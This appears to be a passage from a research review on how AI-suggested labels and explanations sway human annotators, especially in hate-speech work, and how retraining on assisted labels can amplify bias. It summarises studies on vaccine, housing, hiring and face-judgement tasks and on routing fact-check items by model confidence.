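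Neither count is clearly right. People with 20 boxes to consider may overlook a passing mention of a study, in which case the suggestions were useful reminders. Or GPT-4 may have applied the label to anyone who mentioned hearing some information, and the annotators accepted its suggestions. The community workers who wrote the labels had also applied them to quotes from these conversations, so their judgements could help decide between these explanations. Schroeder and colleagues instead used the unassisted crowd's labels as their reference.

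Testing a different model on the assisted labels would not fully solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's, the average F1 was 0.62, higher than either model's score against the unassisted crowd. Labels made with GPT-4's help would therefore probably raise Llama's score too, and lower the score of a model that labelled the quotes as the unassisted crowd did. A fair test needs labels from people who saw no model's suggestions.

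### The same people with and without suggestions

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators work with and without AI assistance, whereas the vaccine study compared different groups of people. The annotators labelled English social media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought was making things better or worse. They worked alone in the first round and corrected labels filled in by a language model in the second.

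Agreement was much higher in the second round. The label distribution changed significantly, as did the combinations of labels. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, which makes it less likely that the changes came from differences between the two batches of comments. Some of the extra agreement may come from practice, since the annotators had already done one round. Measuring how much would require a comparison group that worked without AI assistance in both rounds.

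Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts analysed interviews about AI policy in India, first listing the topics the interviews covered. Two of them started from a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had produced, and mostly merged or deleted topics instead of adding their own. Their combined list had 12 topics, compared with 27 for the two experts who worked without GPT-4. The pairs had read different interviews, which may explain some of the gap.

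All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4's list did not include five of these in any form, including policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it made up only about 6% of the material. Suggestions can evidently narrow what people look for before they label anything, and rare topics are easily missed.

The experts next applied the final list to four new interviews, paragraph by paragraph. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels already marked, and each interview was labelled once each way. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 when the experts worked alone and 0.72 when they saw the model's labels. Kappa was higher with suggestions for every expert and every interview. GPT-4's precision against the experts' labels rose from 44% to 71% and its recall from 58% to 80%, so the circularity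 affects expert labels too.

Unlike the crowdworkers, these experts got faster, going from 96 to 225 words a minute, excluding one expert who was interrupted. Marked-up labels may save more time in an hour-long interview than in a short quote. The experts may also have read less closely, since their agreement with the model rose along with their speed. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value for the rise in agreement, but they calculated it by treating 176 paragraphs in each condition as separate observations, although the paragraphs came from only four people and four interviews.

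### Explanations of hateful posts

Three experiments on hate speech tested explanations instead of suggested labels. All three measured accuracy, so the researchers first had to decide which label was correct for each post.

Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, asked 454 crowdworkers to act as moderators for 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic, for example because they contained swearing. Some workers saw no explanation, and some saw only the name of the group that the post targeted. Others saw a short explanation of the stereotype that the post implied, or of why it was harmless. Either GPT-3.5 or the researchers wrote these explanations.

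The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 points on those that only looked toxic. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by 2.4 points, but this seems inconsistent with their other figures, which put accuracy at 56.4% with those explanations and imply about 57% with none. Explanations also raised the typical time per post from about 11 seconds to 15.

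GPT-3.5 explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly. For one post that stereotyped transgender people, its explanation raised the share of workers who judged the post correctly from 40% to 60%. For another, its explanation wrongly described the post as harmless, and the share fell from 55% to 40%. Zhang and colleagues picked both posts as illustrations, so they are probably not typical, but they show that an explanation can substantially shift hate-speech judgements in either direction.

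The researchers took toxicity labels from an existing dataset, removed posts that they considered mislabelled, and kept a hard post only if at least two of them agreed that its label was unambiguous. They also wrote the moderation rules and the best explanations. The 7.2-point gain in accuracy therefore means that workers moved closer to the researchers' reading of the posts.

This measure is valid for a prescriptive task, but in a descriptive one it would only measure how far the explanations had shifted the workers' opinions. Liberal participants also scored higher than conservatives on all three kinds of post. They may have been better at applying the rules, or the rules may have been closer to what they already believed.

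The choice of standard matters even more in an experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023). *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* reports how 283 people judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asian people, chosen because the classifier was least sure about them. The correct labels came from two students, and the dataset's creators had kept only the tweets on which both students agreed. Six of the 12 counted as hateful. Participants who saw explanations matched the students' labels a little less than half the time, about as often as random guessing would. Either the participants were bad at the task, or the two students' shared judgements are a poor guide to how other people read borderline tweets.

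Nguyen and colleagues also found that explanations may affect annotators' own attitudes. As an explanation, some participants saw each tweet next to a slightly edited version that the classifier no longer flagged. Their agreement with negative statements about China and South Korea rose by an average of 0.19 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for people who saw no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some of the edited tweets were still hateful, and that seeing that the classifier did not flag them made the content seem acceptable.

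Professional moderators were steadier. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third came with the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third had coloured tags on the relevant words, showing for example which ones named the target and which dehumanised it. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, while showing the rule saved no time.

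People wrote these explanations, but the researchers included errors of the kind a model would make. One post in ten came with the wrong explanation, and another one in ten broke no rule. Moderators' accuracy didn't change significantly, even on those posts. With about 2,000 judgements of each type in each condition, the study should have detected any large effect.

Calabrese and colleagues assume that the policy determines a right answer for each post, but they scored the moderators against crowdworkers' labels from an existing dataset. They point out that platforms usually treat their moderators' decisions as correct. Unaided accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%, and a moderator who scored 73% may have applied Snapchat's policy correctly to posts that the crowdworkers had misjudged. This problem weakens the accuracy scores more than it weakens the comparison between conditions, because if wrong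 explanations had swayed many moderators, their agreement with any fixed set of labels would probably have changed.

### When agreement stays the same

A team that doesn't want to adopt a standard may check for bias by measuring agreement with and without assistance. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *More Than Sum of Its Parts* while building a dataset of posts that combine text with an image. Such posts can be hateful even when neither part is hateful by itself. Ten graduate students labelled the posts, with three judging each one. As hints, they saw a model's label and explanation for the text alone and for the image alone, and then labelled the combination.

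To test whether the hints had influenced the labels, Sun and colleagues had the same students label 500 new posts without hints. Kappa was 0.57, compared with 0.59 for posts with hints. They concluded that the hints had a negligible effect.

AI hints can change the labels annotators choose without changing their agreement as measured by kappa. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts. Both call 20 hateful and 60 not hateful, and they disagree on the other 20, with each annotator calling 10 of those hateful. Their kappa is 0.52, and each labels 30% of the posts hateful. If hints then lead them to agree that 60 posts are hateful and 20 are not, with the same 20 disagreements, kappa is still 0.52, but each now labels 70% of the posts hateful.

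The design has other weaknesses. The students labelled different posts with and without hints, so some of their labels might have differed anyway. They had also labelled thousands of posts with hints before the unaided round, so the hints may still have influenced how they read posts. A second group that had never seen a hint would have been a better comparison.

After Sun and colleagues filtered the data, kappa was 0.94 both with and without hints. They treat this as reassuring, but agreement was bound to rise because the filter removed posts on which the students had no clear majority. It also removed posts where the students' majority differed from the intended label. For AI-written posts, that was the model's target label, so the filter removed cases where the students' majority disagreed with the model.

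The gap of 0.02 is some evidence against a strong influence, since suggestions raised agreement considerably in the vaccine and housing studies. The hints were also weaker than a suggested label, because they covered each half of a post and left the students to judge the whole post.

Comparing how often each label appears would have been more informative. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which studies attitudes to homeless people, reports the gap between human and machine rates for each label, as well as the overlap between the two sets of labels. It reports the gap because its partners in city government want to know whether an automated monitor exaggerates how common hostile attitudes are, which overlap scores don't show. Researchers could apply the same check to assisted and unassisted labels, provided they randomly assign comparable posts to each condition.

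### Do suggestions teach annotators the task?

AI suggestions may change labels by teaching annotators the task. For example, a crowdworker may not realise that "civic organisations" includes churches until the label appears next to a quote about a church. If suggestions do teach in this way, the unassisted labels are the worse ones, and a score of 0.47 against them understates how good the model is. Schroeder and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that suggestions teach newcomers a complex task.

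Annotators can feel more confident without understanding the task better, so this evidence doesn't show whether they learned from the suggestions. Each annotator also answered two check questions on which nearly everyone in the preliminary test had agreed. Annotators failed 11.6% of these overall, with no significant difference between conditions. The suggestions evidently didn't stop people from doing the basic task, but the questions were too easy to show whether anyone had learned its subtler distinctions.

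Learning is a less convincing explanation for the policy experts, who had written the topic list themselves and hardly needed GPT-4's labels to learn what the topics meant. Seeing those labels still moved their own closer to the model's. The labels may sometimes have helped them notice a topic they would otherwise have missed, which would be a real benefit but would not teach them anything new about the topics.

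For AI suggestions to teach annotators, the model must also be better at the task than they are. Imamovic and colleagues compared language models with students at labelling evaluative language, and concluded that researchers must check for each new task whether a model outperforms trained non-experts. If it doesn't, annotators who learn from its suggestions will learn its mistakes.

Researchers could separate learning from deference with experiments like these:

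| Experiment | Expected result if annotators have learned | Expected result if they are deferring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the suggestions away and give annotators new items | Their labels still differ from those of people who never had suggestions | Their labels resemble those of people who never had suggestions |
| Suggest one defensible label to half the annotators and another to the rest | Both halves give similar labels | Each half leans towards the label it saw |
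| Plant suggestions that clearly break the guidelines | Annotators reject most of them | Annotators accept many of them |

The first experiment can show that a change lasts, but not that it is an improvement, because annotators may have picked up the model's habits. To check for improvement, researchers need an outside standard, such as labels that the guideline writers assigned without seeing any suggestions. Mikulová and colleagues had a similar standard for grammatical labelling.

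Schroeder and colleagues came close to running the second experiment, since one group saw GPT-4's suggestions and another saw Llama's for the same quotes. Against each group's labels, the model whose suggestions that group saw had an F1 score of 0.79, while the two models scored only 0.62 against each other. Deference would produce this pattern, but so could both groups learning a single reading that lies between the two models. Scoring each group's labels against the other group's model would help to distinguish these explanations, and Schroeder and colleagues have released the data needed.

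When annotators give their own opinions, they have no guidelines to learn, so a better test is to ask them about the same posts some weeks later, without the AI suggestion. If a good argument changed someone's mind, the new opinion should last. But Calabrese and colleagues cite research in which non-professional moderators often changed their minds about a post's toxicity without any new information. The test therefore needs a second group that sees no suggestion either time, to measure this drift.

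Even experts can't supply a standard for every item. Nakamura and colleagues asked outside experts to label 20 texts, the 10 on which language models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about 50% of the time. AI suggestions can change labels most on texts like those in the second half, where it is also hardest to tell whether annotators have learned anything.

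### How much of this applies to hate speech

Suggested labels may well affect hate-speech annotation less than they affected the vaccine study. Many people have settled opinions on what counts as racist, which affect their labels even without AI, while few have one on whether a quote about a food bank belongs under "incentives". Some of the shift in the vaccine study may also have come from annotators noticing labels they had overlooked among the 20. Hate-speech annotators usually answer one question per post, and they can't overlook a label when the only options are "hateful" and "not hateful".

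However, annotators' convictions don't completely determine their hate-speech labels, since the screen layout in Beck's experiments and the explanations in the *BIASX* experiment changed those labels.

The Snapchat moderators seem to have resisted wrong explanations, while the policy experts moved towards GPT-4's answers, possibly because the moderators apply a detailed policy every day and the experts had to interpret topics they had only just defined. If so, hate-speech annotators with thorough guidelines and plenty of practice should be harder to sway than crowdworkers with a two-line definition. This is a guess based on two studies that differ in many other ways, including the kind of assistance.

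None of these experiments randomly assigned hate-speech annotators to see a suggested label and measured how the label distribution changed, or whether it changed more for some groups of annotators than for others. The direction of the effect is fairly predictable from the other subjective tasks, but its size is not. Even a moderate effect could matter once a team takes a majority vote. If 40% of annotators consider a post hateful, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will label it hateful about 32% of the time. If a suggestion raises the 40% to 60%, that figure rises to about 68%.

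## When AI influence amplifies bias

AI suggestions can change many labels without making them more biased. Their effect on bias depends on how the AI's bias compares with the annotators' own and on how much weight annotators give the suggestions. If the next model is trained on these labels, a small bias can grow.

### Copying, introducing, amplifying and homogenising

Suppose a team collects posts in two dialects, and posts in either dialect are equally likely to break its hate-speech rule. Annotators should flag posts in both dialects at the same rate, so any gap is a bias, like the one some annotators have shown against African American English. The table gives the gap in percentage points when annotators move halfway towards the AI's labels.

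| Effect of the AI | Annotators alone | AI | Annotators with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the bias | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Introduces a bias | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Amplifies the bias | 4 | 12 | 8 |

Homogenisation can happen without any of these. If two annotators rate a post 20 and 80 out of 100 for hatefulness, and both move halfway towards an AI rating of 50, their ratings become 35 and 65. The average is still 50, but the difference between the annotators has halved. A team that checks only for a shift in the average would miss the lost disagreement.

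Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that language models often exaggerate the human biases in their training data and sometimes introduce new ones. For example, models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, a preference that is unlikely to come from that data.

A model can amplify an annotator's bias even if it reproduces the bias in its training labels exactly. This can happen when the annotator was less biased than those labels.

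### How much of the AI's bias gets through

A simple formula describes the effect of suggestions on how often annotators flag posts:

assisted rate = (1 − a)h + am

Here h is the rate at which people flag posts without help, m is the AI's rate, and a is the weight that people give to the AI, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they follow it completely). The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for real annotators.

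Suppose people flag 14% of posts in one dialect and 10% in the other, while the AI flags 22% and 10%. With a = 0.5, the assisted rates are 18% and 10%. The gap between dialects is therefore 4 points for people working alone, 12 for the AI, and 8 for people working with the AI.

If people give the AI the same weight for both dialects, the assisted gap always lies between the human gap and the AI's. AI assistance therefore amplifies the bias when the AI's gap is larger and in the same direction, and reduces it when the AI's gap is smaller. With a = 0.5, an AI with no gap would cut the human gap from 4 points to 2, and even a biased AI with a gap of 2 points would cut it to 3. An AI biased by 12 points in the opposite direction would turn the 4-point gap into an equal gap against the other dialect.

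Annotators may also rely on the AI more when they are unsure what a post means, which could produce a gap between dialects that neither they nor the AI had before. Suppose people flag 10% of posts in each of two dialects and the AI flags 30%. If annotators give the AI a weight of 0.2 for the dialect they know and 0.6 for the one they don't, they will flag 14% of posts in the first and 22% in the second. The AI's excessive flagging, though equal across dialects, then adds 4 percentage points to the rate for the familiar dialect and 12 to the rate for the unfamiliar one.

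The formula applies to the average annotator. Majority voting can move the final labels further, as it did in the vaccine study.

### Biased hiring recommendations

The clearest experiment on introducing a bias is about hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose job candidates for interview. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Other people had rated these four candidates' work histories as similarly good. The fifth candidate was unqualified. Names and membership of student and community groups indicated each candidate's race.

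The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked CVs, and also tested the same bias in reverse. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Participants had to favour one group whenever they chose three of the four qualified candidates. The table shows estimates of how often they favoured the white candidates for high-status jobs, based on 1,526 scenarios covering both high- and low-status jobs.

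| AI's bias | AI favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 49% |
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate, towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe, towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference, so the AI introduced the bias. The formula's weight a was about 1 under moderate bias and 0.8 under severe bias. The recommendations could sway even participants who called them poor or unimportant.

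In the hiring experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, participants mostly followed even the severely biased AI. Yet in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson, the lead author, said that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases", and Marin-Llobet and colleagues likewise describe participants as resisting only extreme bias. Each participant saw only one scenario at each level of bias and so had little chance to notice a pattern. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what people do once they recognise that an AI is biased.

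The study's design probably made people more willing to follow the AI. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants lost little by using the AI's recommendation to break a tie. Annotators labelling a hate-speech dataset may likewise follow the AI on borderline posts, but they should be harder to influence on posts that plainly break the rule.

Half the design examined whether taking a test of unconscious racial associations before the hiring task would reduce stereotyped choices. Taking the test first seemed to shift some choices by about 13 points, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

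### What retraining adds

The effect can build up if a team trains a new model on assisted labels and then shows that model's suggestions to annotators. Suppose the labels have a gap of g points and each new model multiplies it by k. If annotators start the next round with the gap that the last round left in their labels, then

new gap = (1 − a)g + akg = (1 − a + ak)g

With a = 0.5 and k = 3, as in the dialect example, the gap doubles every round, from 4 points to 8, 16 and 32. The gap is a difference between two rates, so it can't exceed 100 points, and k would probably fall before it got that high. If k is less than 1, the gap shrinks. With a = 0.5 and k = 0.5, it falls by a quarter each round.

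This calculation assumes that annotators fully absorb the bias. If they instead return to their original gap, g₀, whenever they judge a post for themselves, only the model carries the bias forward:

new gap = (1 − a)g₀ + akg

When ak is less than 1, the gap in this version settles at (1 − a)g₀ / (1 − ak). The table compares the two assumptions for a = 0.5, k = 1.5 and an initial gap of 4 points.

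| Retraining rounds | Annotators absorb the bias | Annotators return to their original gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 37.3 | 7.8 |

After one round, the gap is the same whether or not annotators absorb the bias. By the tenth, it is almost five times as large if they do, and it never exceeds 8 points if they don't. These figures are also illustrative, as no study has established realistic values of a and k for hate speech.

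Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed a related case in which some new training examples come from people working without a model and the rest come directly from the latest model. If no model adds more than δ to the bias in its training data, the total added bias can never exceed

δ × (all new examples / new human examples)

With δ = 2 points, the limit is 4 points if half the new examples come from people and 20 points if only a tenth do. A steady supply of independent human labels limits the bias however many times the model is retrained. But this limit doesn't hold when every annotator sees the model's suggestions, because none of the new labels are independent.

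Their experiments also showed that accuracy can be a poor indicator of bias. In one image-classification test, retraining on a growing dataset improved accuracy but also increased bias.

### From 53% to 61% in a face experiment

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on this kind of feedback. They involved 1,401 participants in total, although the central comparisons had 50 people per group.

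In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of 300 new groups as more sad. The bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15, so k was about 5.

Another 50 people first did the task alone, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of 300 more groups of faces, they then gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. When the network disagreed, they switched 33% of the time. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's for that group, also shifted, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of 50 trials to 61% in the last.

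Participants couldn't have copied those first answers, so they must have picked up the network's tendency from earlier trials. By the last block, their rate had moved about three-quarters of the way from its original level to the network's.

Relative to the first group, the process amplified a bias from 3 points to 11. But the second group had almost no bias on average before interacting with the network, so the process introduced a bias in that group. Glickman and Sharot call the result a feedback loop, though the experiment covered only one cycle and did not train another network on the new answers.

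#### Was it the AI or its label?

Bias did not grow in the same way when people learned only from other people. In this version, 50 participants saw the first group's answers and then judged new faces. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly different from the first group's 53%. Another 50 people saw those participants' answers, and their own first answers barely changed.

This comparison alone doesn't show that people are more easily influenced by AI, because the network was much more biased than the human participants, so there was more bias to learn. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more versions in which they misled participants about where the answers came from.

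| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block | Switched when the source disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | AI | 51% | 61% | 33% |
| Network | Another person | 51% | 55% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49% | 55% | 32% |
| People | Another person | No significant change | No significant change | 11% |

Both the source of an answer and its label affected how bias developed over time. The label had an especially strong effect on switching. People changed their answers about as often in response to human answers labelled "AI" as to real AI answers, which is evidence of automation bias. In the vaccine study, by contrast, the "AI" label made little difference.

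#### Accurate AI and unnoticed influence

Glickman and Sharot found in a different task that the same kind of learning can improve judgement. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Participants worked with three algorithms in turn: one always gave the correct answer, one overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points, and one made large random errors.

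With the accurate algorithm, participants' average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased algorithm, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. They gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's answer, so neither change came from copying. In other groups, participants worked with only one algorithm for longer. Those with the accurate algorithm improved by an average of 3.6 points, and those with the biased one became more biased by an average of 5.0 points.

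These effects are much weaker than the one in the face task. Even the 5-point increase is only a fifth of the algorithm's own bias, so the value of *a* varies between tasks.

Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. After putting the change in accuracy and the change in bias on a common scale, the researchers found no difference in actual influence. The comparison depends on how they scaled two different kinds of change, but it suggests that asking annotators whether an AI has influenced them is a poor test of its influence.

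### Why noisy labels made the bias grow

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network had amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. To test this, they trained the network on four sets of labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Network's bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
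| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels, 53% of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

When the labels were otherwise correct, the faces were the best guide to the answer, and the bias stayed at 3 points. When the labels were random, the faces didn't help predict them, so the most accurate strategy was to answer "more sad" every time, which matches 53% of the labels. Since only half the groups were truly more sad, this strategy gives a bias of 50 points. People's answers fell between these extremes.

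Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, show mathematically why this happens. Consider a classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible on data where 75% of items have one label. If measurements for the two labels overlap heavily, with averages only half a standard deviation apart, their formula implies that the classifier will choose the common label about 99% of the time. Any change that reduces this bias also makes the classifier less accurate. (They also identify a second kind of amplification, caused by giving weak clues too much importance, which developers can reduce without losing accuracy.)

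The same reasoning can apply to dialect. Suppose a classifier can recognise a post's dialect but can't tell whether the post is hateful. If annotators flag 55% of posts in one dialect and 45% in the other, the classifier will match the most labels by flagging every post in the first dialect and none in the second, which widens the gap between the dialects from 10 percentage points to 100.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea by blending pairs of pictures. One picture determined the correct label and the other the group, and the researchers varied how visible each was. Models amplified the bias when the group was much easier to recognise than the label, and reduced it when the group was hard to recognise. Hate-speech classifiers may therefore be at risk of amplifying bias, because dialect is often obvious from a few words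 while hatefulness can depend on context. However, the experiments used only images and artificial groups.

Noise pushes a classifier towards whichever label is more common. In most hate-speech datasets that is "not hateful", so noise can reduce the number of flagged posts. If annotators flag 14% of posts in one dialect and 10% in the other, and the classifier can recognise only dialect, it will make the fewest mistakes by flagging nothing, which removes the gap between dialects but makes the classifier useless.

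Developers usually try to prevent this by giving rare labels extra weight during training, but this can make classifiers assign those labels too often. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used such weights to train classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. People had judged about 22% of the comments in the evaluation set hostile. Classifiers trained on human labels wrongly flagged about twice as many comments as they missed, so they flagged more than people did. The training weights may explain this, although the paper did not isolate their effect.

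### Are subjective tasks more at risk?

The face experiment gives some reason to think that subjective tasks suffer more amplification, because people often disagree on them. Principled disagreement isn't random, but it has the same effect as noise when the training data leave out its cause. Suppose 60% of annotators find a certain kind of joke hateful and 40% don't, each for considered reasons. If the data contain one annotator's label per joke and nothing about who gave it, the classifier can't predict which jokes will get which label, so it is most accurate when it flags all of them.

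Unlike random noise, principled disagreement can be preserved. If the team keeps every vote, it can train a model to predict that 60% of annotators would flag the joke. If it also records relevant facts about the annotators, the model may learn who tends to disagree. Taori and Hashimoto found that models whose outputs match the proportions in their training data are more stable under retraining. That helps a team that wants to describe opinion, but it doesn't tell a platform whether to remove the joke, since the platform couldn't reasonably remove 60% of identical jokes at random.

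The face task also had correct answers, so a rate of 65% was demonstrably too high. Whether flagging every example of the joke is an error depends on the rule.

Much of the noise in the face experiment probably came from giving people only half a second to look at 12 faces. An objective task can be just as noisy if it is difficult or rushed, and people may agree closely on a subjective one. How well the training data explain the labels predicts amplification better than whether the task is subjective, because subjectivity is only one possible reason for a poor fit.

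Glickman and Sharot's last experiment used a more subjective question, asking participants which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Participants chose white men 32% of the time at first. After they saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, this rose to 38%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. The AI images increased an existing preference, but the experiment didn't test whether the effect was larger than it would have been on an objective task.

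### After the suggestions stop

The retraining calculations show why it matters whether annotators keep a bias when they work alone. In Glickman and Sharot's face and dot tasks, participants saw the AI's answers throughout. The financial-manager experiment measured choices after participants had stopped seeing the AI images, but Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, looked for a lasting effect on annotation with five experts in medicine and four in teaching.

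The experts marked steps in students' reasoning, such as proposing a diagnosis or weighing evidence. Three of the medical experts and two of the teaching experts received suggestions from a model, while the other two in each field never did. The table shows how much more the experts who received suggestions agreed with the model than those who didn't, as a difference in Krippendorff's alpha.

| Stage | Medicine | Teaching |
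| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any suggestions | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| With suggestions | +0.07 to +0.14 | +0.08 to +0.14 |
| After suggestions stopped | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| After a later round of suggestions stopped | +0.04 | 0.00 |

The influence seems to have lasted in medicine and faded in teaching. However, the later round used models trained on each expert's own earlier labels. When Schulz and colleagues measured agreement with those models instead, they found no lasting increase in medicine (−0.04) and almost none in teaching (+0.02).

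Schulz and colleagues consider the bias negligible. Experts who saw suggestions agreed with those who didn't about as much as the latter agreed among themselves, and the two groups used each label at similar rates. But the groups were so small that one person could change the result, and differences of 0.02 or 0.03 existed before anyone saw a suggestion. The study therefore gives only weak evidence of a lasting effect, and it can't rule one out. The model was also mediocre, and the experts rejected almost half its suggestions. Crowdworkers using a better model might adopt more of its labelling tendencies.

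### The missing experiment on hate speech

Marin-Llobet and colleagues state that biases compound across generations of models as people act on biased outputs and their decisions enter the next model's training data. The hiring experiment supports the claim that people adopt an AI's bias, and the face experiment shows that a model can exaggerate human bias. But neither experiment included repeated retraining, so compounding across generations remains a prediction.

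No published study of hate speech appears to have tested the full loop, in which annotators see a classifier's labels, their answers train a new classifier, and annotators then see the new classifier's labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* comes closest. In each of ten rounds, a classifier selected 50 comments, received labels for them, and was retrained. But people or language models had supplied those labels in advance, without seeing the classifier's answers, so its bias could not influence them.

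The same research shows a kind of bias that might enter such a loop. On the topic of border control, all four language-model setups labelled comments as hostile to immigrants far more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. If annotators gave those labels a weight of 0.5, their own rate would rise by about 23 to 31 points. Border control was a small topic and barely affected the overall score, so a team that looked only at that score could miss the problem.

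Classifiers trained on the language models' labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of errors had a confidence above 90% when classifiers were trained on GPT-5.2's labels, compared with 2% to 14% when they were trained on human labels. If people review only the comments a classifier is uncertain about, more of these confident errors will go into the next training set uncorrected.

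To test whether bias compounds, researchers would have to run several rounds of assisted annotation and retraining, alongside a second series in which annotators never see a model's labels. They would need the second series because a classifier can exaggerate the bias even in purely human labels. Comparing the gap between dialects in the two series would show how much of the growth in bias came from the model's suggestions.

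## Ways to assist annotators while keeping their judgement independent

The surest way to stop a model's suggestion from influencing an annotator is to hide it. A team can still save work by letting the model label some items alone and giving people the rest. Jain and colleagues tested this approach at Google DeepMind, then tested which kinds of help made people more accurate on the items they received.

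### Routing by confidence

The experiments used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence, reason about each claim and give a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts, took the most common verdict as the AI's label, and used the share of remaining attempts that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence. If 24 of 33 usable attempts end in "accurate", the confidence is 0.73.

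The AI's labels were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for majority votes of unassisted crowdworkers. But the AI did much worse when its attempts disagreed. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. These sentences are 14.6% of the total, so giving them to people adds

0.146 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points

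which raises overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues picked the threshold of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the figure may be slightly flattering. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

Routing questions to people when the AI is unsure works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this on questions about general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 points.

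### What to show people on the difficult sentences

Jain and colleagues next compared ten groups of crowdworkers, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows the accuracy of individual ratings from five of the groups on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What people saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
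| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and labels | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two reports arguing for opposite labels | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the combination of search results and evidence significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and didn't lower accuracy when the AI was wrong. Adding reasoning and labels helped even more when the AI was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when the AI was wrong because annotators clearly over-relied on it. Showing a label with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning.

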